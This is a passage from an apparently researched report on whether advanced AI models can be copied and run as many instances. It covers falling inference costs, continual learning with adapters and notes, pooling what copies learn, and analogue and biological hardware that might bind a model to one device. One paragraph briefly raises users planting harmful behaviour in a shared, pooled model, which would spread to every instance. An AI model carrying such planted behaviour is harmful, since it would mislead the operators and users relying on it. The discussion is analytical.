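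Inference used in this way adds to the one-off cost of training, but the finished model costs no more to run than another of its size, so the gap between the two costs widens. Ord thinks developers could do something similar with language models by having a model reason at length and then training it to produce the same answers with less reasoning. He is unsure how much this would improve models, because the gains might level off quickly or require ever larger models.

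Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) discusses Toby Ord's claim that reinforcement learning improves models mainly by teaching them to make good use of longer outputs. If he is right, each gain makes the model more expensive to use. Ord also compared two charts of o1's results on a mathematics contest, which OpenAI published with the model. A hundredfold increase in inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, it would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

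Epoch AI agrees that gains from reinforcement learning come largely with longer outputs, but it doubts the factor of 10,000. The charts have few points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since. In one set of smaller experiments, a newer method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as an older one.

### How fast does a given ability get cheaper?

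Inference costs would be a lasting obstacle to running many instances only if they stayed high. Most estimates show the cost of a given level of performance falling rapidly, though they differ enormously on the rate. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of the cheapest model that reached a chosen score on a benchmark. That price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score and benchmark. Miessler cites Epoch's headline figure of 50-fold a year in *What Happens When AI Stops Being Artificially Cheap*.

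*The Price of Progress* estimated that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, based on the cost of running a whole benchmark instead of the price per token. Reasoning models often have a low price per token but write many more tokens, so the price per token can make them look cheaper than they are. The study also started in April 2024, after some of the steepest early price cuts, and included almost ten times as many models per benchmark. It estimated a 5.3-fold yearly fall for graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and 11.7-fold for contest mathematics. The estimate for repairing software was 4.7-fold, but it used only 13 data points and had a 90% confidence interval ranging from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

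Epoch AI now says its 2025 figure "isn't ideal evidence" because it leaves out reasoning models and is unusually easily distorted by models trained for the benchmarks. In September 2026, its researchers Luke Emberson and David Roodman published a new estimate that counts the tokens each model uses. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of a given score fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. For example, a model that OpenAI released in January 2025 reached a certain score on GPQA Diamond for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for $0.0004 a question.

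Counting tokens can also make the fall in cost look steeper, because newer models often need fewer tokens for the same result. To solve about 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 used about 5 million in December. The total cost fell about threefold, even though each token cost roughly three times as much.

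In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) found a much smaller fall in the price per token at constant capability, about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. Zhu's index covers models across the whole market, whereas the other studies concentrate on the cheapest ways to reach a score. It also uses posted prices per token, so it misses any saving from shorter answers. The central estimate ranges from 29% to 59% a year, depending on how Zhu treats measurement error and suspect benchmarks. The index fell in 2025 and was roughly flat in the first seven months of 2026, though estimates over such a short period are very uncertain.

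Zhu also tried to measure the price of a completed task. The central estimates rise over two of the three periods studied and fall over the other, but all the intervals include both a rise and a fall. The main problem is that Zhu had to apply token counts from July or August 2026 to earlier months. Zhu has withdrawn a per-task result reported in an earlier version of the paper. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Epoch AI's study, so they neither confirm nor contradict its 13-fold figure.

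### Why the frontier keeps getting more expensive

The cost of running the best available model rose even as each level of performance became cheaper. *The Price of Progress* estimates the rise at 3- to 18-fold a year on its three benchmarks. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score requires a hundred times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as before. On GPQA Diamond, about half of the measured progress was associated with higher spending on inference. Spending made much less difference on the mathematics and software benchmarks.

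Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that some of the rise is due to models taking on larger tasks. Suppose one model completes an hour's worth of human work for $5, and a later one completes 40 hours' worth for $200. The cost per task has risen 40-fold, but each dollar buys as much work as before. The number of workers that AI could replace depends on its cost for each hour of human work it completes.

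METR regularly estimates the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Ord points out that charts of how this length has grown leave out what the work costs. He writes that over seven years, models became 4,000 times larger and generated about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. He also found that a model's cost per hour of human work can rise steeply near the limit of its ability. For GPT-5, it was about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks.

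Redwood Research tested whether longer tasks had become possible only because developers spent more. It estimated the longest tasks that models complete at least half the time while staying under a cost limit. That length still doubled about every three months when the limit was set at between a quarter and a thirty-second of what a person would cost. Ord's figures show that a model can be very expensive to run at the limit of its ability, but Redwood's result suggests that the length of task it can complete affordably has not fallen far behind.

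### The ARC puzzles

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver sees a few examples of coloured grids before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, OpenAI showed that a preview of its o3 model could solve most of these puzzles if it used enough inference. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that the model scored 75% at $200 a task and 88% at more than $1,000. *The Price of Progress* puts the more expensive setting at about $3,000 a task.

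Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 75% in November 2025 for $0.49 a task, a 400-fold fall in cost in eleven months. By early 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 98% at $0.52 a task, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*. A budget of $1,000 would have paid for at most one puzzle at o3's higher setting, but would pay for about 1,900 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which also solves a larger share of them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 Leaderboard* shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. The o3 preview would have reached that limit after 50 puzzles, even at its cheaper setting.

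This is much faster than any of the average rates, and ARC-AGI-1 is probably a favourable case. The puzzles are short and have definite answers, and their format has been public for years, so developers can train on similar ones. The o3 preview was also a demonstration of what very heavy inference could achieve, before anyone had tried to make that result cheap. The cost of an ability such as running a company's software project for a month may not fall as quickly.

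### How long would a high price last?

Suppose a new system can do the work of a skilled professional but costs $1,000 an hour to run. A developer that spends $1 million a day could keep about 42 instances going around the clock. At $10 an hour, the same budget would run about 4,200. If the price falls by a factor of g each year, the time this takes in years is

ln(1,000 / 10) / ln(g)

With a tenfold fall each year, it takes two years. The table shows how much the answer depends on the rate.

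| Yearly fall in price | Basis | Time from $1,000 to $10 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | Epoch AI's 2026 estimate | 1.8 years |
| 10-fold | Assumed | 2 years |
| 5-fold | Low end of *The Price of Progress* | 2.9 years |
| 3-fold | Better algorithms alone, from the same study | 4.2 years |
| 1.7-fold | Zhu's price per token | 9 years |
| 1.4-fold | Cheaper chips alone | 13 years |

The threefold rate is the best guide to how many more instances a fixed stock of chips could run. *The Price of Progress* calculated it from open-weight models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Competition among sellers of these models prevents large markups, which matters because a company that cuts its price by accepting a lower profit can't run any more instances on the same GPUs. The last row uses the finding, cited by Pilz and colleagues, that GPU computation per dollar doubles about every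 two years.

Prices also seem to fall fastest when an ability is new. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that in Epoch AI's data, costs fell 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (just under 5-fold a year). If the rate slows steadily from 66% to 32% over those two years and then stays there, the first hundredfold fall takes about 16 months and the second almost three years. Epoch AI suggests that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until competitors arrive, in which case part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins.

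The fall in prices could also slow or stop. Epoch AI thinks there is probably a size below which models can't have strong general abilities, however well a developer trains them. It also says that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and that benchmarks may overstate their abilities. A chip shortage could raise prices temporarily. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to make frontier models more expensive while everyday users move to smaller models that would soon match today's frontier.

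If each new frontier system also starts at a higher price than the last, the wait for an affordable price gets longer each time. Suppose a system's price falls tenfold a year once it exists, but each year's new system starts at three times the price of the last. Each system then takes about half a year longer than its predecessor to reach $10 an hour. If starting prices instead rose 18-fold a year, each system would take 15 months longer. Such a rise could not last, since three years of it would multiply the starting price by almost 6,000.

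### Cheap abilities and expensive files

The ability becomes cheap mainly because developers release new models, and the original model may stay expensive to run. Zhu found that the posted price of a given model fell only about 7% a year, compared with 40% for a given level of capability. Posted prices may lag behind costs, and better chips and software also make old models cheaper to run. But if someone stole the weights of the $1,000-an-hour system, the smaller models that later replaced it would not make those weights cheaper to run. By the time the thief could afford to run them, other models would probably offer the same ability for less, perhaps with open weights.

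High inference costs therefore delay running many instances with a given ability, but on present evidence they don't prevent it. They would prevent it only if the cost stopped falling while it was still too high for wide use. The newest abilities may always be too expensive for wide use, so a few instances could continue to do things that millions can't.

During the delay, the developer and its richest customers have the ability almost to themselves. Even at $1,000 an hour, a few dozen instances could be worth running on AI research or on finding flaws in important software. If those instances speed up research on cheaper models, they also shorten the delay. Governments and safety researchers can study the system while few copies exist, but only if the developer tells them about it. Once prices start to fall, the same budget can pay for more instances every year, with no new breakthrough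 or larger training run to serve as a warning.

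## Would models that keep learning after deployment still be copyable?

In continual learning, a model keeps learning from experience after deployment and retains what it learns. Present language models do little of this, since what an instance learns during a conversation disappears with its context. A model that did keep learning would still consist of numbers in a computer, so its operator could copy it at any time, along with everything it had learned. But its instances might no longer share one set of weights, which could make running many of them far more expensive.

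### Where a model could store what it learns

A system can store what it learns in its context, in external notes, in a small set of added weights called an adapter, or in the model's own weights.

| Place | Typical size for one instance | Can instances still share the main weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Context | About 4 MB of text per million tokens, plus a much larger cache while the model runs | Yes |
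| External notes | Kilobytes to megabytes | Yes |
| Adapter | Often under 1% of the model | Yes |
| All the weights | 1 TB for a trillion weights at one byte each | No |

As a model reads, it saves intermediate results for every token so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* puts this cache at 320 KB per token for Meta's Llama 3 70B. At that rate, a million tokens of experience would take 320 GB, more than twice the size of the model's weights at two bytes each. Training produced about 0.075 bits of weights per token, roughly 35 million times less. Newer designs have smaller caches, but a cache that keeps growing for months would still use up memory that other instances need.

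Notes are much smaller. A program can keep them in a database and add the relevant ones to the context or, when the context fills up, have the model summarise it and continue from the summary. *Prosaic Continual Learning* predicts that such methods will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027. But it also reports that Kimi K2.5 tended to treat notes at the start of its context as important even when they were irrelevant to the task.

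The most common adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). The developer leaves a large grid of weights W unchanged and trains two thin grids, A and B, whose product it adds to W. If W has d rows and d columns, it contains d² weights, while A and B together contain 2dr, where r is a small number called the rank. With d = 10,000 and r = 16, LoRA adds 320,000 weights to the original 100 million, or 0.32%. Google's Titans design is similar. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, a small memory module changes its own weights as the model runs, while the main model stays frozen.

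### Copying an experienced instance

Suppose an instance spends six months learning how an insurance company handles its claims. Whoever runs the model can save the instance's weights, adapter, notes and context, load them on other machines, and have 200 copies with the same experience working that day. Giving 200 people six months of experience takes 100 person-years. The operator can also restore an earlier version if the instance learns something harmful.

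Learning stored in weights is harder to move to a different model. Another developer's model can read plain-text notes, but an adapter works only with the base model it was trained on. In a later essay, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) expects this to tie customers to one developer, since changing models would be like replacing an experienced employee with a new intern. The same problem would arise when the developer released a new model, unless it had kept records of the old model's work to train the new one on.

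Every change to the weights also means that earlier test results may no longer hold. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of updating a deployed model is the loss of its certification, because benchmark results, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights. Copying can help, because an operator can stop an experienced instance from learning, test it once, and deploy thousands of identical copies. But if each copy then continues to learn separately, the results will soon no longer apply to any of them. Patel therefore thinks that monthly or quarterly inspections would make more sense than a single check before release.

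### The cost of separate weights

If every instance had its own version of all the weights, batching would no longer work, because each reading of the weights would serve only one instance.

A server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs, each with 288 GB of memory, has 2.3 TB in total. A model like Mistral Large 4, with a trillion weights at one byte each, takes up 1 TB. If each instance needs its own set of weights, the server has room for two instances. If all instances share one set, 1.3 TB is left for contexts, enough for about 430 instances at an assumed 3 GB each. Separate weights therefore cut the number of instances the server can hold more than 200-fold.

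The loss is smaller when measured in text produced. For each token, an instance with four GPUs to itself reads only its active weights and its context, about 55 GB. At full memory speed that takes 1.7 milliseconds, so the instance could write nearly 600 tokens a second, and the two instances together about 1,200. When 430 instances share weights, they use almost all the experts between them, so each step reads nearly the whole memory and takes 36 milliseconds. Each instance then writes about 28 tokens a second, and all of them together write 12,000, ten times as much as the two separate instances. Real servers are slower than this, but the comparison shows where the loss comes from. If the model used all its weights for every token, each of the two separate instances could write only about 32 tokens a second, and sharing would produce almost 190 times as much text.

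Giving each instance its own weights would waste more GPU time if agents often wait. While such an instance waits for a test to finish, its four GPUs sit idle unless the operator loads another terabyte of weights to serve someone else.

Patel estimates a larger penalty. He says a sparse model such as DeepSeek-V3 runs most efficiently with more than 2,400 sequences at once, and that a lone user with separate weights might get less than a hundredth of that efficiency. His estimate is larger because he compares the lone user with a full batch, while even 430 streams leave most of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity idle.

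The efficiency penalty depends on how many instances share each version of the weights. A company with several thousand busy agents could give them all one version, updated with the company's experience, and lose little efficiency. An individual with a single agent would bear the full penalty. Patel concludes that personalised weights would strongly favour large organisations.

### How adapters keep the saving

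Patel's estimate assumes that each customer needs changes to all the weights. With adapters, the server can do the expensive multiplication by W for the whole batch and then add each instance's own correction, which takes much less work:

output = Wx + B(Ax)

Here x is the instance's input to that layer. Suppose each adapter takes 1 GB, a thousandth of the model's size. Each instance on the B300 server then needs 4 GB instead of 3, so about 325 fit instead of 430, a loss of a quarter. If every instance had its own full weights, the loss would be more than 99%. With 10 GB adapters, about 100 instances would still fit.

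Adapters preserve batching only if they can hold what an instance needs to learn. Transformer describes them as suitable for small updates but unable to handle larger changes of skill. They may be good enough for simple facts. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught small Qwen models invented facts one at a time, for example that a metal called Zorvathine melts when it gets colder. They usually merged each adapter into the weights before teaching the next fact, which produces a new full set of weights. In another test, they kept the adapters separate and left the original weights unchanged. After twenty facts, the models with separate adapters correctly answered 44% of questions that required them to apply earlier facts or combine them with other knowledge, compared with 46% for the models with merged adapters. An operator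 would need to keep the adapters separate to share the base weights, and doing so barely reduced accuracy in this test, although twenty facts are much less than six months of experience.

### Does lasting learning need new weights?

*Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (Patel, 2025) makes the best-known case that notes and long contexts are not enough. Patel describes spending over a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. The models improved when he corrected them but lost the improvement when the session ended. He compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one failed attempt and giving written advice to the next. He also reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sometimes undid an improvement it had worked out with him because its summary of the session left out the reason for it.

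In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, imagines a language model trained on no text about linear algebra and then given several textbooks on it. The ideas build on one another, so a reader can't understand eigenvectors without first understanding matrices. A human student's brain changes slowly as she reads, which lets her understand later pages. The model's weights stay fixed, so it has to make sense of the textbooks within one pass through its layers each time it produces a token. Byrnes predicts that it would fail to go beyond the textbooks, however many notes it wrote.

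A critic in the same discussion replies that the model could work out an idea, write an explanation suited to its own way of reading, and build on that explanation in later passes. The cached results for the explanation would then serve much the same purpose as changed weights. Byrnes answers that such an explanation is just more textbook. They disagree about whether any text could let a model grasp a new system of concepts in so few steps, and as Byrnes says, nobody has run the experiment.

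Putting a single fact in the context works well. When O'Neill and colleagues did this, the unmodified model's answer at least contained the fact 91% of the time. Some researchers expect this to extend to whole jobs as contexts get longer. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, quoted in Transformer, thinks further scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human continual learning. If so, instances can gain experience and still share every weight. But if Byrnes is right that lasting expertise needs changes to the weights, the cost of running many experienced instances depends on how well adapters can hold those changes.

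### Pooling what copies learn

People can share what they have learned only by teaching, which is slow. Hinton argues in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that digital models can share much faster, because thousands of identical copies can study different data and then average the changes to their weights. He says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

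For a single training step, averaging the weight changes calculated by several copies gives exactly the change that one model would make using all the data, provided the copies start with the same weights and each uses an equal share of the data. Developers already train large models this way, with the copies spread over many GPUs.

Merging copies by averaging their weights becomes an approximation once the copies have trained separately for many steps. Consider a toy model that multiplies two weights and has to produce 6. One copy might learn the weights 2 and 3, and another 3 and 2. Their average, 2.5 and 2.5, gives 6.25. If the copies had instead drifted to 1 and 6 and to 6 and 1, the average would give 12.25, even though each copy would still produce 6. The further apart two copies' weights are, the less reason there is to expect their average to be a good model.

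Copies of a model that learn separately can sometimes be merged by averaging their weights. In federated averaging, which Google researchers introduced in 2016, many phones train copies of a model on their own data and a server repeatedly averages the results. In an early test, averaging two digit-recognition networks trained on different data produced a better network if they had started from the same random weights, and a much worse one if they had not. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, lets copies of a language model train separately for hundreds of steps between averages, and it matched ordinary training in its tests. But those copies were all learning to predict the same kind of text. Instances at an insurance company and a hospital could work apart for months and learn very different things, so averaging may not work as well for them.

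Averaging also dilutes what only one copy has learned. If learning a skill changes a weight by 1 in one copy out of a thousand, and that weight stays the same in the rest, averaging changes it by 0.001. The developer could add the changes together instead, but then each change may interfere with the others.

Experiments by O'Neill and colleagues show how serious such interference can be, although they added facts one after another instead of combining copies that had learned in parallel. When they taught each fact by repeating a statement of it, the model answered only 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly after twenty updates. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. Switching the later facts to varied examples raised accuracy on the earlier fact by about 38 percentage points, while the way they had taught the earlier fact made no clear difference.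 Some of the forgetting was incomplete. When a model could no longer answer any question about a fact, it typically kept about 69% of the increase in probability that training had given to a statement of that fact.

A developer can collect records from many instances and train one model on all of them, which avoids the need to combine weights. In one method, called on-policy self-distillation, the teacher is the model with everything from a long session in its context, and the student is the same model without it. Training makes the student's predictions more like the teacher's, so the weights retain what the model learned in the session. The developer can then give the updated weights to every instance, and batching works as before.

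Patel had something close to this in mind when he predicted large gains from continual learning. An AI that learned on the job and combined the lessons of all its copies would, in effect, be learning every job in the economy at once. He thought it might quite rapidly become a superintelligence, even without better algorithms. But he says that merging many customers' versions into one model may be harder than updating each separately, and he asks how a developer would stop users from planting harmful behaviour in the shared model. Pooling would spread any planted behaviour to every instance. A company may also refuse to let its competitors benefit from what an instance learned while working for it.

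### How far continual learning had come by late 2026

According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that continual learning might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Patel gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by 2032. In December 2025 he wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, according to a comments page on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. He expected developers to release early, partial versions, so he didn't think the first to make progress would get far ahead of the others.

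In late 2026, developers still froze the weights of most models before release. In Clark's *Import AI 482*, the founders of Noeri, a new company that has raised $110 million, say that most AI "is trained once and then frozen" and promise systems that keep learning. Another start-up, Engram, says its models are always training. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, co-founder Jessy Lin says the aim is to build knowledge of a particular job or task deeply into the weights.

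Some products learn from use. Cursor Tab, which suggests edits to programmers, handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from which suggestions people accept. But it combines what it learns from everyone into one model that all users share. As of June 2026, Patel had seen no product that updated its weights differently for different users. He attributes this to low sample efficiency, meaning that with present methods a model learns too little from each example for one person's sessions to improve it.

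*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model learned to use tools, then to answer finance questions, then biology questions, with 500 examples of each. GEPA, a method that rewrites the system prompt, improved the finance results by almost 40% but lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only a form of self-distillation that changes all the weights finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels. In another test, on facts that had changed in Wikipedia, reinforcement learning was best at replacing old knowledge, though errors in the reward could disrupt it.

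These results are a problem for batching, because the methods that lasted best across subjects changed all the weights. But for agents working through a chain of related tasks, a written playbook and full retraining both improved on the original model, although success still fell as the chains got longer. Qwen3-8B is also far smaller than frontier models, which may make better use of notes. *Learning on the Job* (2026), which tested agents with frozen weights, shows that a store of past experience can help larger models too. With it, Mistral Large went from succeeding in none of four attempts to succeeding in three on several tasks, though it still failed at many others.

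### Brain-like AI and cheap training

Byrnes expects a different, more brain-like kind of AI to overtake language models. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that the brain's cortex is a fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that its design must be simple enough to fit in the human genome. He thinks that once researchers discover something similar, one AI design will be able to learn any job by doing it, as people do. He guesses that a single gaming GPU could run such a system at human level and speed, and could also train it from scratch. He estimates that training would take less than a thousandth of the compute developers were using for language models in 2022.

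If he is right, most of the gap between the compute needed to train a model and to run it disappears. A thousandth of Chinchilla's training compute is about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, which a GPU sustaining 10^14 FLOP per second would complete in 68 days. Training would then take as much compute as running one instance for ten weeks, compared with 140,000 years for DeepSeek-V3.

Copying would still save a great deal of computation. Training a million such systems separately would take nearly 190,000 GPU-years, while copying one would take no further training and would also pass on what it had learned. Losing batching would matter little, because each instance would have its own GPU anyway. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips for hundreds of millions of instances when the first such system appears.

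Cheap training would matter more for who could have such a system. Byrnes estimates that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train one once the method was known. Keeping the weights secret would then do little to limit its spread, since groups without a copy could train their own.

The brain shows that a general learner can manage with far less data than a language model needs, but not how much computation a digital version would take. Byrnes's figure rests on his own reading of how the brain works. He acknowledges that simulations based on theories of the cortex have so far produced only toy models. His rough guess is that such AI will arrive in 5 to 25 years.

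## Could future hardware tie a model to the machine it runs on?

Copying weights works because digital computers that run the same program on the same numbers get practically the same result. A digital circuit counts any voltage in one range as 0 and any voltage in another as 1, so small differences between chips don't matter. But keeping the two ranges apart takes energy and precise manufacturing. Hardware without this safeguard might need far less power, but a model might then work only on the device it learned on.

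### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described this possibility in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) and called it mortal computation. He had in mind analogue hardware, where a physical quantity such as a current directly represents a number. Manufacturers could let the devices differ in unknown ways, because learning would find settings that suit each one. Those settings "are only useful for that specific hardware instance" (quoted in Kleiner, *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation*, 2024), so what a device has learned is lost when the device dies. Hinton expected large savings in energy and manufacturing costs, and thought mortal computation might be the only way to run a network of a trillion weights on a few watts.

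Ordinary training doesn't suit such hardware, because the backward pass requires an accurate mathematical description of every layer. Hinton's alternative runs the network forward twice, once on real data and once on false data. Each layer adjusts its own weights to respond strongly to the real data and weakly to the false data, so it needs no information about the layers after it. Researchers have used this method to train small optical networks. Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *Training of Physical Neural Networks* and considered it far from clear that such methods can match ordinary training at a larger scale.

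A mortal device can pass on its knowledge only through distillation. The new device learns from the probabilities that the old one gives to different answers, including wrong ones, because these contain information about how the old device generalises. Hinton calls this process slow and painful.

Hinton compared mortal and digital computers in several lectures in 2023, including one in Cambridge titled "Two Paths to Intelligence" (CSER, *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture*, 2023). He did not predict that mortal computers would replace digital ones. He concluded that large-scale digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, because identical copies can pool what they learn and because backpropagation, the usual training method, scales much better than anything yet found for analogue hardware.

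### Why a model tuned to one device does worse on others

A simple example of the problem is a device that should output exactly what it receives but instead multiplies its input by s(1 + e). Here s is an adjustable setting, and e is a small manufacturing error with mean zero and variance σ² across devices.

If the operator leaves s at 1, the mean squared error is σ² on every device. If training on device A tunes s to 1/(1 + e_A), the error on A disappears. With the same setting, device B multiplies its input by

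(1 + e_B) / (1 + e_A) ≈ 1 + e_B − e_A

Both errors now contribute, and the mean squared error is 2σ². Tuning has removed σ² from the error on device A and added σ² to the error on the others.

*Cross-chip transfer in quantum photonic neural networks* (Bashir, Behera and colleagues, 2026) derives a general version of this result for small manufacturing differences. If tuning can remove a fraction f of the expected squared error, the error falls to 1 − f times its original value on the chip used for training and rises to 1 + f times that value on other chips.

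They also simulated small chips that calculate with pairs of photons. At one level of manufacturing variation, settings trained on a single chip had a relative error of about one in a million on that chip and 13% on others. The best alternative was to train one set of settings on many simulated chips, with a new random sample at each step, which gave an error of 8.5% on chips not used in training. In a test that sorted genuine banknotes from forgeries, with much greater variation between chips, settings trained on one chip were at least 99.9% accurate on that chip and 67.9% accurate on others. The shared settings were 93.7% accurate on other chips.

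A different method gave similar results in a simulated optical network that recognised handwritten digits. In *Perfecting Imperfect Physical Neural Networks with Transferable Robustness using Sharpness-Aware Training*, Xu, Luo and colleagues (2024) looked for settings at which small changes hardly affect the error. A network trained on one device with an earlier method was 92.3% accurate there, but only 58.6% accurate on devices with different errors of the same size. Their method kept accuracy at 95.2% after the transfer.

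Settings that depend on a device's exact behaviour can also fail while the device is intact. On a real optical chip, Xu and colleagues found that ordinary training gave at best 80% accuracy, which fell to 7% when the temperature changed by no more than two degrees, while their more tolerant settings kept working. A mortal model may therefore need continued training just to keep what it has learned.

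Some hardware comes closer to Hinton's idea because its behaviour is hard to describe. *Optimizing Physical Neural Networks through Device Variable Selection* (2026) reports on small electronic devices whose response depends on which electrodes carry the input and which carry control voltages. The researchers ran the training 250 times for each task with two devices of the same type, and the preferred electrode arrangements differed between the two.

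### Moving weights between analogue chips

The simple device above is mortal only if nobody measures its error. An engineer who knows both errors can multiply the setting from device A by (1 + e_A)/(1 + e_B), and device B will then work perfectly. Kleiner distinguishes two readings of Hinton. In the first, a mortal computation is an ordinary computation that no outside programmer fully knows, so better measurements could make it copyable, as they could for this device. In the second, it relies on physical properties that ordinary computation can't capture.

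The most developed analogue hardware for neural networks, analogue in-memory computing, fits the first reading. It stores each weight as the conductance of a tiny memory cell in a grid. The chip applies a voltage to each row, and the current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage. The currents in a column add up, so column j gives

I_j = G_1j × V_1 + G_2j × V_2 + …

The grid does the multiplication and addition that a layer needs in one physical step, without moving the weights. This also makes the weights easy to read. If the chip applies a voltage to one row at a time, the column currents show that row's conductances, so reading all 262,144 weights in a 512-by-512 grid takes 512 steps.

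Writing the weights to another chip is less exact. The chip writes a value, reads it back and corrects it several times, but a small error remains, and the values drift afterwards. In *Analog Foundation Models*, Büchel, Chalas and colleagues (2025) note that the pattern of this noise varies from chip to chip, so they trained two small language models to tolerate such noise in general. One round of this extra training is enough for any number of chips, and it used less than 1% as many tokens as the original training. With realistic simulated noise, the models did about as well as digital versions compressed to half a byte per weight.

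It may not even be necessary to train the weights again. In November 2026, Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, simulated Phi-4, a language model with 14 billion weights, on analogue chips a day after programming. Its accuracy fell from 74.4% to 27.0%. Much of the loss came from a few very large weights, which force a cell's limited range to cover too wide a span of values. The researchers spread these weights out with a rotation matrix R, using the identity

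Wx = Rᵀ(RW)x

which holds because RᵀR is the identity matrix. The chip stores RW, and a digital circuit then applies Rᵀ to undo the rotation. Together with a similar treatment of the inputs, this raised accuracy to 72.2% without changing what the model had learned.

Small adapters can correct errors too. *Efficient transformer adaptation for analog in-memory computing via low-rank adapters* (2024) reports that adapters raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on a reasoning test from 38% to 71%, still about 15 points below the digital model. In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (October 2026), Li, Wu and Chen kept the main weights fixed on the analogue cells and trained adapters to suit both the task and the hardware's faults. If an adapter turned out to work on only one chip, the developer would have to retrain a very small part of the model for each new chip.

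The evidence for large models comes from simulations. Büchel and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tests on real chips had covered only networks with fewer than 50 million weights. Training a model on analogue hardware is also much harder than running a finished one. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) describes training as an open problem and running finished models as a good match for the technology. The review by Momeni and colleagues says that an ideal training method would be robust to differences between copies of a device, but that no known method fully achieves this. The version published in *Nature*, *Training of physical neural networks* (2025), describes hardware of this kind as still confined to small laboratory demonstrations.

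*Hinton* (2023), a post by the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension, led to a suggestion to combine both approaches for devices that are harder to measure. An engineer would scan the old device, transfer its settings to the new one as well as possible, and then use distillation to correct the differences. The copy would not be exact, but it would have much less to learn than a blank device.

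An engineer can learn something about the weights in even a sealed device by changing one input slightly and seeing how the outputs respond. If each weight took one measurement, measuring a trillion weights at a million per second would take about 12 days. That is slow compared with copying a file, but very fast compared with training a surgeon. Nobody has done this for a large network, and the weights in a complicated device may affect one another too much to measure separately.

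### Other hardware that limits copying

Analogue chips are only one way hardware could limit copying. The table covers them and four other cases, using the conditions given at the start: the learned state can be copied, running the model costs little relative to training it, and there are enough machines to run many instances.

| Hardware | Condition that fails | Maturity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Analogue devices trained on their own quirks | Copying | Small laboratory demonstrations |
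| Analogue chips programmed from a file | None in principle | Small networks on real chips, language models in simulation |
| Living neurons | Copying, low running cost relative to training, and supply of machines | Early commercial systems for research |
| Today's quantum models | Supply of machines | Small experiments and simulations |
| A model stored as an unknown quantum state | Copying | Hypothetical |
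| Models fixed in silicon | Copying from chip to chip | First chips, with a small model |
| Encrypted weights with hardware-bound keys | Copying, for anyone without the keys | On sale in data-centre GPUs |

### Living neurons

Cortical Labs, an Australian company, grows neurons on a chip whose electrodes can stimulate them and record their activity. In 2022 its researchers reported that a culture of about 800,000 human or mouse neurons had learned to play the video game Pong somewhat better than chance. In 2025 the company began selling a self-contained system, the CL1, which it says can keep the neurons alive for up to six months.

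Nobody knows how to copy what such a culture has learned. The electrodes record electrical activity from only some of the cells, and the learning probably lies in the strengths of a vast number of connections between them. Electron microscopes can map connections, but only in dead, preserved tissue. Even with a complete map, no existing tool could set the same connections in a second living culture, so the second culture has to learn the game for itself.

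In the Pong experiment this was no great loss, because the researchers saw improvement within minutes of play. Keeping a culture alive for months takes far more effort than training it that briefly, so the second condition fails as well. But a culture that took years to learn a profession would be valuable and would have no backup.

### Quantum states

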